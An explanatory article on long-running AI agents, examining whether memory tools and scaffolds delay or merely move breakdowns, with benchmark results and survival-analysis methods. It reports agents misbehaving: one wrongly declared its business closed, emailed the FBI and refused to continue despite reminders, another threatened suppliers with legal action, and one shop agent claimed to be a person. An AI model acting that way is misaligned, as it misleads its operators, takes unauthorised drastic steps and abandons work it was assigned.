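# Do memory tools and added structure keep AI agents coherent over long runs?

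## Long agent runs and what is built around the model

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model receives a text describing a goal and the situation so far, chooses an action, receives the result as more text, and chooses again. Most agents do jobs that last minutes or hours, such as fixing a software bug, but companies and researchers have also left agents to run a shop, manage a simulated company or play a long video game for weeks.

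Such runs often start well, with the agent finding suppliers, setting prices and making its first sales. Later it stops doing anything useful and waits day after day, repeats one action, or declares the job over. This has happened in simulations such as Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025). In a real shop that Anthropic ran in its San Francisco office, the agent sold goods at a loss and for a time claimed to be a person, but it then went back to normal work. Agents have also struggled in long video games.

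People who build agents try to keep them coherent over long runs by adding components around the model, such as a place to keep notes, a routine that summarises old text, a customer database, or a second agent that supervises the first. To judge whether any of these helps, we need to know what information the model has at each step and what it has lost.

### The loop

A language model takes a text and produces a continuation, so everything it does depends on the text it receives. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) starts from this observation. The model's parameters normally stay the same throughout a run, so nothing carries over from one call to the next unless a program puts it back into the text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a model alone is therefore not yet an agent. It needs memory to carry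 its state across calls and tools to act on the world, and a surrounding program has to supply both.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that program for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Other agents work in much the same way. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the task, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as "send email" with an address and a message. The program, not the model, sends the email. It then adds the request and its result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model for the next decision.

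In Codex, the agent loop stops and returns control to the user when the model replies without calling a tool. A run of several weeks has no user waiting at the keyboard, so the surrounding program usually needs a way to keep the agent going, such as an automatic reminder to continue.

A shopkeeping agent might have tools for email, web search, the bank balance, stock levels and prices, and one that advances time to the next morning. These tools are its only contact with the shop. If it last called the stock tool on Tuesday, its text still shows Tuesday's stock level, and nothing in the loop marks that number as old.

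The scaffold is everything around the model that shapes its work: prompts, tools, memory, the rules for which text the model gets, and any other agents involved. Many developers now call this the "harness". As Gertler and colleagues point out, some writers use "scaffold" only for what developers assemble before a run and "harness" for the program that executes it, but in practice the program keeps reassembling those parts during the run, so the two overlap.

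### Why a long run does not stay in view

The prompt grows with every step, but it must fit within the context window, which is the maximum amount of text a model can use in one call, including its own output. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, one of the strongest of 2026. At most 922,000 of those tokens can be input, enough for several long novels.

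A one-million-token context window is still too small to hold a full run of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens on average, roughly sixty to a hundred times the size of the window. Some of those tokens may be intermediate reasoning, which need not stay in the history; Anthropic's interface, for example, generally strips reasoning from earlier turns. But incoming emails, search results and stock reports add to the tokens the model writes.

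Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the text in the window grows, an effect it calls "context rot". A longer history also takes more computation. Suppose a run has 4,000 steps and each adds 500 tokens. The history ends at 2 million tokens, but because the program resends all of it at each step, the model would process about 4 billion tokens over the run (500 × (1 + 2 + … + 4,000)). Bolin explains that providers avoid most of this by reusing earlier computation, so computation grows linearly instead of quadratically. The reuse works only where the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same, so a scaffold loses some of this benefit whenever it rewrites early history.

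Some part of the scaffold therefore has to decide what the model sees. The crudest rule is trimming, in which the program drops the oldest text once the total reaches a set size. (Anthropic also uses the word for more selective cuts, such as removing only old tool results.) Dropping the oldest text is predictable and takes little compute, but it ignores importance, so a supplier's account number is lost along with the small talk around it.

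Compaction replaces a long history with a summary, usually one the model writes itself. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes an agent whose program checks the length of the history after every tool result and, if it has passed a threshold, compacts it before the next call to the model. Early versions of Codex produced a plain written summary when the user gave a command. The current version compacts automatically, and part of what it carries forward is encrypted, so someone reading the log later cannot see everything that was kept.

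A memory tool differs in that the agent has to act to use it. The agent can write text to storage outside the context window and read it back later. In the version Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents, the storage is a directory of files. The model calls the tool to view, create, edit or delete a file, the developer's program carries this out, and the result comes back as text, as with any other tool. The files remain after the context is trimmed or compacted. They influence a decision only if the agent wrote down the right information, opens the file again, and the information is still true. Anthropic's interface automatically adds an instruction to check the directory before doing anything else and to "assume interruption", because the context might be lost at any moment.

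All three involve choices about what to keep, which the agent may be unable to undo. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is hard to tell in advance which tokens later steps will need. A scaffold can keep a complete log of the run outside the context window and let the agent fetch parts of it on demand, as Anthropic's own service does. The agent can then recover lost text, but something still has to prompt it to look.

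### One order of soft drinks

In an invented example, an agent runs a single vending machine. Its scaffold keeps the standing instructions and the latest 30,000 tokens of history, and gives the agent no way to keep notes. Backlund and Petersson used the same 30,000-token limit in most of their runs. The agent takes about twenty steps a day at 600 tokens each, so it can see only the last two and a half days of history.

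On Monday morning the stock tool reports four cans of cola. The agent finds a wholesaler and emails an order for 48 cans of cola and 48 of lemonade, with a delivery address and an account number. On Tuesday morning the wholesaler confirms the order for $70, with delivery on Friday. The agent then changes the price of crisps, answers a complaint, collects cash and haggles with a second supplier. By Friday morning its context window goes back only to around midday on Tuesday, so it no longer includes the order or the confirmation.

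If all goes well, the van arrives on Friday afternoon, a notice reaches the inbox, the cans appear in storage, and the agent has someone move them into the machine. The agent can lose track of what is happening at several points in this process.

On Friday morning the machine has no cola, and the agent's context window may no longer contain any record of the order it already placed. Ordering cola is sensible given what the agent can see. But it pays a second time, and money that should have gone on crisps is spent on surplus drinks. Since deliveries take four days and the window covers two and a half, the same thing can happen the following week.

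Suppose the scaffold compacts instead of trimming, and the summary includes the line "drinks arriving Friday". The agent reads this on Friday morning, assumes the drinks have already arrived, and asks for the machine to be restocked. The tool returns an error because storage is still empty. Waiting until the afternoon would solve the problem. But if the model writes that the wholesaler has failed to deliver, that claim becomes part of its context, and the steps that follow from it are to demand a refund and look for a new supplier. The delivery notice arrives while the agent is doing this and may go unread. A larger context window would not have prevented the mistake, since the agent could have made it with the full confirmation in view.

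The order can also fail after delivery. The cans are in storage, the text records a successful delivery, and the agent treats the matter as closed. Sales stay at zero because the machine is still empty, but the agent decides that its prices must be too high and cuts them.

### Coherence and peak ability

Each of these steps, such as sending an order or checking a storeroom, is easy for a model that can write a working program. The example tests coherence, which is whether the agent keeps acting sensibly towards one goal over the whole run. This differs from peak ability, which is how hard a single step the model can manage when it has everything it needs in front of it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page makes the same distinction, describing the test as aimed at reliability over long horizons and not at "single-shot reasoning".

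Suppose an agent makes a serious slip once in every thousand steps on average, and any slip it doesn't repair ends the run. If it repairs none, its chance of getting through 4,000 steps is 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 2%. Halving the rate of slips raises this to about 14%. If the agent keeps the original rate but notices and repairs nine slips out of ten, its chance is about 67%. This calculation treats slips as independent, but in real runs one wrong sentence in the text makes the next more likely, as the quarrel with the wholesaler shows. Still, it suggests that lasting through a long run depends heavily on recovering from slips, which a test of single hard steps measures very little.

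### What builders add

The additions address different points at which the agent can lose the drinks order. Notes and memory tools let the agent record the order before the text that mentions it disappears. Anthropic explains in a 2026 engineering post on long-running applications that in a context reset, the scaffold clears the window completely and starts a fresh agent from a written handover, whereas after compaction the same agent continues with a shortened history.

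Stored lessons and skills let an agent use what it learned earlier. A lesson might be a rule to check storage before restocking, and a skill might be a tested routine for placing an order. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats memory and reusable skills as work that builders move out of the model and into the system around it.

Business records keep facts in a fixed form, such as a table of open orders or a file on each customer, so that the agent need not reconstruct them from old messages. Required checks are steps that the scaffold imposes before work can proceed. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) describes one kind, a verifier that tests whether the agent has done the task instead of relying on the model's claim that it has. In the drinks example, a check could keep an order open until the cans are in the machine.

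Other builders divide the work between a manager agent, which sets goals or reviews decisions, and specialist agents, each of which handles one part of the business in its own context window. In games, builders mostly add maps, lists of current goals and text descriptions of the game state. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it mentioned navigation aids like these among the help that earlier Claude models had needed to play Pokémon.

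Each addition is based on a guess about what the model can't do on its own, as Anthropic says of every component of a harness. The guess can be wrong, and even when it's right, something else may have ended the run. So any addition should be tested to see whether the agent lasts longer with it or just fails in a different way.

The vending machine example shows why the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the agent without notes keeps ordering drinks twice and runs out of money in the fifth week. Its builder adds a memory tool, and the double orders stop. But on the first Friday, the agent writes in its file that the wholesaler does not deliver. It reads that line every morning, so it refuses to buy from its only supplier and again makes its last sale in the fifth week. A builder who counts only double orders will report that the notes worked, even though the agent trades for no more days than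 before.

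## How to tell a delayed breakdown from a moved one

The builder in the last example counted double orders, saw them stop, and concluded that the notes had worked. To find out whether the notes make the agent last longer, the builder needs to know what day useful work ended and what ended it in every run, both with and without notes.

### Setting up the comparison

The builder should write down what counts as a breakdown before any run starts. For a vending machine, it might be the first day of a stretch of at least 14 days without a sale or a restock, provided that neither resumes before the run ends. The last condition matters because agents sometimes recover. In one run that Backlund and Petersson describe, Gemini 2.0 Flash announced after about 245 messages that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it reread an old delivery email, found that the goods had arrived, had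 the machine restocked and made some sales. A builder who chooses the definition afterwards can date this breakdown at message 245 or deny that it happened, depending on which makes the added tool or structure look better.

The record should list the cause of a breakdown separately from its symptoms. Two of Backlund and Petersson's agents broke down in different ways after assuming too early that an order had arrived. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to report its daily fee to the FBI as a crime, while o3-mini wrote its tool calls as ordinary sentences for about 1,300 messages. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar pattern in 1,794 runs by coding agents, where errors began early and symptoms surfaced late. Whoever labels the causes should trace each breakdown back to the first wrong belief, ideally without knowing which runs had the added memory tool or structure.

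Then the builder changes one thing and keeps the model, the task and the token budget the same, with several runs in each condition. If the simulator allows it, both conditions should use the same set of random seeds, so that both agents meet the same customers and delays. The set should contain more than one seed. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, using a single seed. This makes the models easier to compare but doesn't show how they would do in a different market.

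### What the usual measures miss

An owner cares about final money, but that figure combines how long the agent worked with how well it worked. Survival to the end doesn't show how well the agent worked either, since an agent can survive by doing very little. The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. In CEO-Bench, Kimi K2.6 reached day 500 in all three of its runs, but its best run ended with about $44,000 of the $1 million it had started with. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in two runs and finished the third with $11.3 million. Neither measure explains these results, and *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, makes the same point about final outcomes in general.

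The number of days until sales stop is a closer measure of breakdown. Backlund and Petersson report an average of 102 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But a full machine keeps selling after its operator has given up, so this measure dates the breakdown too late. It also includes days when the agent sells at a loss. And it can make a planned exit look like a failure: GPT-5.6 Sol had wound its customer base down to zero by day 420 of its $11.3 million run.

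Other measures look at what the agent does. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of decision periods with any tool call in each 30-day stretch and takes the lowest. An agent can keep this figure at 100% just by checking its bank balance. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tries to detect the moment of collapse from the mix of tools in a five-step window. It computes the entropy of that mix, −Σ p log p, where p is each tool's share of the calls, and dates the "meltdown" to the first step at which entropy is high and has just jumped. This catches an agent that switches between tools without a plan, but it would miss one that calls only the tool for waiting until tomorrow, because a single repeated tool has an entropy of zero. It may also flag healthy runs. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which Khanal and colleagues attribute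 to more ambitious strategies.

A single run is less reliable when results vary widely between runs. Of the 16 pairings of model and scaffold in MerchantBench, Qwen3.7-Max with a scaffold called Hermes earned the highest average assets, but the standard deviation across its three runs was 55% of that average. A small spread doesn't prove that an agent works well, because an agent that fails in the same week of every run also has a small spread.

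The most useful record for telling a delayed breakdown from a moved one is the date and cause of each breakdown. Recording how much money the agent had at the end also shows whether the extra days were worth anything.

### Adding up the causes

Let T be the day on which an agent breaks down. The survival function S(t) = P(T > t) is the probability that it is still working after day t. The daily risk, or hazard, h(t) is the chance that an agent which has lasted until day t breaks down on that day. If each breakdown has one cause, the small daily risks add up:

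h(t) = h₁(t) + h₂(t) + h₃(t) + …

When the total h is constant, S(t) is approximately e^(−ht), and the median life (the day by which half the runs have broken down) is 0.693/h.

Suppose forgotten orders end 1.0% of surviving runs each day and bad deals end 0.5%. Then the builder gives the agent notes, which cut the daily risk from forgetting to 0.2%. The result depends on whether the notes also create a new risk, as the false line about the wholesaler did when the agent reread it every morning.

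| | Forgotten orders | Bad deals | Stale notes | Total daily risk | Median life | Still working after day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 1.0% | 0.5% | none | 1.5% | 46 days | 22% |
| Notes, no new risk (delayed) | 0.2% | 0.5% | none | 0.7% | 99 days | 50% |
| Notes that go stale (moved) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 50 days | 25% |

In both of the lower rows, the notes cut the risk from forgetting by four fifths. In the last row, forgotten orders cause one breakdown in seven, down from two in three. The agent still runs only about four days longer before breaking down, even though a report on forgotten orders alone would look excellent.

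Counting failures can also make a delayed breakdown look like a moved one. If the builder follows 30 runs without notes until they all break down, about 20 will end in forgotten orders and 10 in bad deals. With notes that add no new risk, about 9 will end in forgotten orders and 21 in bad deals. Bad deals roughly double because the runs last longer, which gives the agent more days on which to make one. The 30 runs cover about 4,300 working days instead of 2,000, so the rate of bad deals is still about 0.5% a day. The builder should therefore divide the number of breakdowns from each cause by the number of days the agents were at risk.

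### Runs that stop before the agent does

Backlund and Petersson ended each run at 2,000 messages unless the agent went bankrupt first. If an agent was still selling at that point, its breakdown date is unknown and we know only that it lasted at least that long. Statisticians call this right-censoring. The results list 67 days until sales stopped for the human participant and 102 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the human was still selling when the five-hour session ended, so the 67 days are a minimum.

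*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) treats runs that reach its 20-step limit as censored and plots Kaplan–Meier curves, the standard way to estimate S(t) from such data. In an example with five runs, three break down on days 20, 40 and 80, and two are cut off while still working, on days 60 and 100. On day 20 one of the five runs fails, so estimated survival drops to 80%. On day 40 one of the remaining four fails, which lowers it to 80% × 3/4 = 60%. The run cut off on day 60 leaves the count without lowering the curve. On day 80 one of the last two fails, which halves survival to 30%. The area under the curve gives an average of 66 days of work in the first 100. Treating the two cut-offs as breakdowns would give 60, and leaving those runs out would give 47.

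The method assumes that runs which hit the limit would have fared like the others if they had continued. A message limit undermines this assumption because the agent's behavior affects how many simulated days pass before the run reaches it. An agent that writes notes uses messages on them and gets through fewer simulated days, while one that only waits can cover months. A limit in simulated days avoids the problem.

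### Does the risk stay the same?

The medians in the table are based on a constant daily risk. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model for AI agents using data from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes in half its attempts. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted these results about as well as METR's own curve.

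If that is right, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this was 59 minutes. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. An agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life (ln 0.8/ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that predicts 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Similarly, an agent that completes each step with constant accuracy p and never corrects its mistakes has a chance s of finishing H = ln s/ln p steps. Half of its runs then last 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from the same assumptions but finds that models' accuracy does not stay constant over long tasks, and that they may correct their mistakes.

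METR's data also gave some reason to doubt that risk is constant. Across its models, the task length at which a model succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which it succeeded 50% of the time, while constant risk predicts a factor of about three. Ord gave up the constant-risk hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis fitted the curve S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k). In this curve, risk is constant if k = 1 and falls over time if k is smaller. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

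However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves cannot establish that risk falls within a task. If half of all tasks carry a constant risk of 4% an hour and the other half 1%, the average risk starts at 2.5%. After 50 hours, most of the attempts that haven't failed are on the easier tasks, so the average has dropped to about 1.5% even though no task has become safer. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant risk, the fitted k was 0.53.

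Running the same task several times helps separate the two explanations, because large differences between tasks make runs of the same task succeed or fail together. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's repeated runs found no evidence that the risk of failure falls over the course of a task, and signs that it rises for the five strongest models in the earlier of two data releases. That conclusion holds only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, which was not the case when Zhao tested it on chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts on 24-step chains but only 573 of 800 on 48-step chains, mostly because the longer chains came with longer lists of numbers to read.

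Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, examined steps within runs, using nine mostly older or smaller models. A constant risk per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, yet average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Mittal interprets this drop as rising risk, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the average includes steps taken after an agent had already gone wrong, and those agents rarely recovered.

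An agent's ability to recover from errors may matter more than the exact shape of the curve, as the earlier arithmetic on slips suggested. A simple model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also supports this. In the model, each step has a 3% chance of an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of ending the run. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent repairs nothing, and about 60% survive if it has a 25% chance per step of repairing an error.

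None of these studies follows one business for months, so constant risk is only a convenient starting assumption for a shop, and it is unsafe to extend the results of a short test to a longer run. Suppose the notes in the example are accurate for 60 days and then go stale, adding a risk of 2% a day. On day 60, 66% of agents with notes are still working, against 41% without, so a two-month trial would favor the notes. By day 120, agents with notes are doing worse, with 13% still working against 17% without.

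### How many runs are enough

Suppose 30% of runs reach day 100 without an addition and 60% reach it with one, which would be a large improvement. A builder who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs this many runs in each condition:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / 0.3² ≈ 42

Here 0.45 is the average of the two success rates. Most studies of long runs use far fewer than 42 runs. Backlund and Petersson used five per model, and Chen and colleagues and Shi and colleagues used three. Khanal and colleagues also used three, but on each of 396 shorter tasks, so their averages are much more precise. Cost is an obstacle. The best CEO-Bench run by Claude Fable 5 cost $265, and 84 runs at that price would cost about $22,000.

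With five runs per condition, the better scaffold in this example would tie or lose about a quarter of the time. With three, it would do so about 35% of the time. Even three successes against three failures is weak evidence. If the addition made no difference and three of the six runs succeeded, all three successes would fall in the same condition one time in ten. With five runs per condition and a 50% success rate with or without the addition, the runs with it would show at least two more successes in about one comparison in six.

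Recording when each run breaks down gives more information than recording only whether it passed or failed. A builder needs about 54 breakdowns in total to tell a daily risk of 1.5% from one of 0.7%, the delayed case in the table. That means 27 runs per condition if the builder follows every run until it breaks down. Telling 1.5% from 1.4%, the moved case, would take about 6,600 breakdowns, more than any builder will collect. A trial of ten runs that finds no clear difference may have missed a real delay, so it does not show that the breakdown moved. The causes of the breakdowns are better evidence of that. For example, several runs might end after the agent acted on a false note, which could not happen before it had notes.

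### Other explanations for a longer run

Builders often switch to a newer model in the same month that they add a tool. If the agent then lasts longer, either change could be responsible. To separate the two effects, builders can test both the old and new models with and without the tool. At a minimum, they need to test the new model without it.

An addition may also help only because it makes the model do more computation. An agent that writes notes every evening spends extra tokens thinking about its day, which might help even if it never opened the file again. A useful control is an agent that writes the same notes to a file that the scaffold then deletes. The same problem arises when the whole scaffold changes. When Chen and colleagues moved Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from their own minimal scaffold to Claude Code and Codex, the agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and did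 worse, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the scaffold's design from the effect of the amount of work done.

In a real shop, customers also change. People who enjoyed talking an agent into discounts may get bored after a month, and if the builder adds a price check that week, the check will appear to have caused the drop in discounts. Running two shops side by side, one with the check and one without, would help separate the two effects, as would switching the check on and off in alternate weeks.

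Finally, the agent may be bad at the task over any length of time. When Chen and colleagues cut CEO-Bench to 50 days, no model they tested finished with more money than it started with, so a loss after 500 days doesn't necessarily mean that an agent became incoherent. A builder can check for this by running only the first few weeks, with and without the addition. If the agent already fails in those weeks, it needs to get better at the task before anyone can learn much from how long it lasts.

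## Giving the agent notes and memory tools

Builders often start by giving the agent a place to write notes. *Vending-Bench*, a 2025 simulation by Backlund and Petersson that several later business tests build on, gave every agent three memory tools. Every model still had runs in which it stopped acting coherently. That result alone doesn't show whether the tools helped, because the agents might have lost coherence even sooner without them.

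### A vending machine and three places to write

The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2 to operate one vending machine with twelve slots. It finds products and wholesalers with a search engine and orders by email. The simulator looks up what each wholesaler really sells and has GPT-4o write the reply. Goods reach a storage area a few days later. A second agent, which stands in for a person on site, moves them into the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Sales depend on price, variety, weekday, season and weather. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which includes cash and unsold stock at its purchase price.

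In most runs the scaffold trims the history to the latest 30,000 tokens. To make up for this, the agent can use a scratchpad, a key-value store and a vector database, none of which has a size limit. The scratchpad holds free text. The key-value store holds short facts under labels, such as a supplier's email address under the supplier's name. The vector database stores each passage with a list of numbers representing its meaning, so a search for "late deliveries" can find a note about a van that never came.

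Backlund and Petersson planned five runs per model and had one person do the same job for five hours.

| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped | Days until the window was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human | $844 | one session only | 67, still selling | not applicable |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
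| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged more than twice the human's net worth. In its best run it tracked the daily sales of each product and identified weekends as busier, but in another run it sold nothing. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average came from one good run, since the other four failed within days without a sale.

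The runs usually went wrong much as the drinks order did in the earlier example. On the morning of the promised date, the agent told the on-site agent to restock before the goods had arrived, then took the resulting error as a sign of a worse problem.

In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent also misread the rules. It believed ten days without sales would end the business, although the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for a support team that did not exist, sent urgent appeals to an unnamed executive team, and declared the business closed. When the simulator charged the next $2, the agent concluded someone was stealing from a closed account and emailed the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". The scaffold kept sending its standard reminder to continue the mission. The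 agent still had $476 by its own count, but it replied that the business was dead and that only law enforcement could deal with the matter now, and its last message was empty.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked storage once, before a delivery came, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It then threatened legal action every day, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second.

Backlund and Petersson also list forgotten orders as a cause of failure, but forgetting played little part in these two cases. Each agent knew about its order but drew the wrong conclusion about where the goods were. A note would have helped only if the agent had already learned, and written down, that deliveries can come after the morning.

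### What the agents did with their notes

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad each day, covering what had sold, what was in stock and whether the day had been good. It never read these summaries back from the scratchpad. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may still have helped the model reason. Each summary also stayed in the model's context until the scaffold trimmed it from the history.

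The model with the best average result did not use its scratchpad as a long-term memory. Claude 3.5 Haiku relied heavily on the scratchpad and made almost no sales. The human participant wrote down suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, the kind of detail that trimming would remove.

Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of history, with five runs at each size. Agents with larger windows did worse. The use of memory tools did not differ significantly between the three sizes, although an agent that uses notes to make up for lost history should use them more when it loses history sooner.

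Two benchmarks from 2026 also found that more history does not reliably help. One of them, *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), had agents run a simulated startup for a year with the latest 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns in view. Three of the four models tested this way earned the most with 30 turns, and GPT-5.4 earned the most with 20. Each model earned less when it had more turns in view than its best setting.

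The other benchmark is *EcoGym*, in which Hu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had agents run an online content platform, among other businesses. Gemini 3 Pro attracted the most users when it could see the latest 128 steps, and its results fell steadily as the window grew to 1,024. The agent takes one action a day for 365 days, so the largest window should hold the entire run. Gemini 3 Pro therefore did worse with its full history in view than when the scaffold dropped most of it. Gemini 3 Flash's results instead fell at middle window sizes and recovered at 1,024.

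These experiments varied how much history the model saw. They either left its memory tools in place or involved none. Every agent in Vending-Bench had memory tools, so the study shows that the tools do not prevent breakdown, but it did not measure whether they delay it.

### Did a full window cause the breakdowns?

Backlund and Petersson conclude that memory limits probably did not cause the breakdowns, for two main reasons. First, if long input impaired the models, sales should falter while the context window is still filling, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full. Second, across the nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the window filled was only 0.167. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation.

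The timing is evidence against long input as the only cause of failure, but not against forgetting. The scaffold drops old text only when the window is full, so an agent that fails because it lost an old fact must fail after the window fills. In seven of the nine models, sales stopped after that point. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the clearer exception, since it stopped selling on day 8 on average and filled its window on day 32.

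The low correlation depends on a single model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and filled its context window on day 111, whereas models usually filled the window first. Its mean and worst net worth are both $273.70, and its mean and lowest sales are both 118 units, which suggests that its row describes a single run, like the human's row, instead of five. The correlation across the other eight models is about 0.81. This figure is calculated here from the published averages and is not reported by Backlund and Petersson.

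The higher figure does not show that full windows cause breakdowns either. The dates when the window fills and when sales stop are both counted in simulated days, and models add different amounts of history per day. Suppose one agent adds 300 tokens a day and another adds 1,000. The first fills a 30,000-token window on day 100, and the second on day 30. If both stop selling after 45,000 tokens, for whatever reason, the first stops on day 150 and the second on day 45. The agent whose window fills later also stops selling later, even if the window had no effect on either.

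A breakdown can also delay when the context window fills. An agent that has given up and only waits for the next morning adds very little text, which may be why Gemini 2.0 Pro took 111 days to fill its window. Eight averages of widely varying runs are also weak evidence for any correlation. It would be more useful to check, in each run, whether the agent's first wrong belief came before or after the scaffold dropped the text that would have corrected it.

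### Adding memory to the same agent

An ablation gives more direct evidence than a correlation across models, because the model and the task stay the same. Hu and colleagues carried one out with two Gemini models in their own version of the vending business, which lasts up to 365 days with at most four actions a day. The agent always sees its latest 128 steps. Hu and colleagues then compared four kinds of added memory:

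- Working memory keeps the latest turns in full and compresses the ones that drop out.
- Symbolic memory extracts figures such as the cash balance after each step, along with the current plan, and puts them in the prompt as a table.
- Episodic memory stores past events and retrieves those that resemble the present situation, favouring recent ones.
- Mem0 is a commercial memory product.

In the first three, the scaffold stores and retrieves information, so the agent doesn't have to remember to open a file. The table shows average final net worth.

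| | No added memory | Working | Symbolic | Episodic | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5,675 | 10,099 | 9,661 | 8,127 | 7,360 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11,274 | 13,679 | 15,567 | 18,939 | 15,406 |

All eight results with memory are better than those without it, by 21% to 78%. This is the most encouraging evidence for memory in a simulated business, but the four gains in each row share one baseline, so one unlucky set of baseline runs could produce all four.

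It is also unclear how much the runs varied. For what appear to be the same baseline results, *EcoGym* gives standard deviations of about 630 and 1,040 for the two models in one table and about 4,100 for both in another. Assuming five runs per condition, as in the main vending results, all eight gains are much larger than chance would likely explain if the smaller figures are right and hold in every condition. With the larger figures, only Gemini 3 Pro's gain from episodic memory is more than twice its standard error.

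The gain from working memory is also hard to attribute to remembering distant events, because the module mostly keeps recent turns and the agent could already see 128 steps. But in a simulation of freelance work, working memory made Gemini 3 Pro perform worse.

Even if the gains in final money are real, the added memory may have improved buying and pricing without delaying any breakdown. Hu and colleagues do not report when agents stopped working with and without each module. Their simulator also puts goods on sale as soon as they arrive, so agents can't make the mistake of trying to restock too early, which ended many Vending-Bench runs.

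*LiveMACE* (2026) also makes a controlled comparison between paired trading accounts that run the same model in the same market, one with memory from earlier trading and one without. In one case, the account with memory was worth $10,178 by 13 May, against $9,993 for the account without it. The pairing is a good design, but one case lasting a few days can't show how large the effect of memory usually is.

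### Remembering facts and finishing tasks

Memory products are often tested with questions about past events, which takes fewer resources than repeating a full run. For *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected records of agents working on websites, databases, software and games, and wrote 2,496 questions about them. Examples include what value an object had at a certain step and what had to be true before an action could succeed. Each memory system processed a whole record once, and the same model, Qwen3-32B, then answered the questions from what the system had stored.

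Qwen3-32B answered 52% of the questions correctly when it had the plain record in its context window. All 15 existing memory and retrieval systems did worse, with scores from 12% to 46%, including 21% for Mem0. Only Zhao and colleagues' own system did better, at 57%. It stores the record as a graph of states linked by cause and effect, and it can search by keyword when searching by meaning does not find enough.

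Zhao and colleagues used records from a simple grid world to find where memory systems lose information. When they gave the model the original steps it needed, it answered 46% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 27% when they gave it one system's stored version of the same steps, so that system had lost information while writing its notes. With another system's stored version, the model answered 37% correctly, but this fell to 21% when the system had to find the right passages itself. A summary that is good enough for a conversation can leave out a number or state change that a later action depends on.

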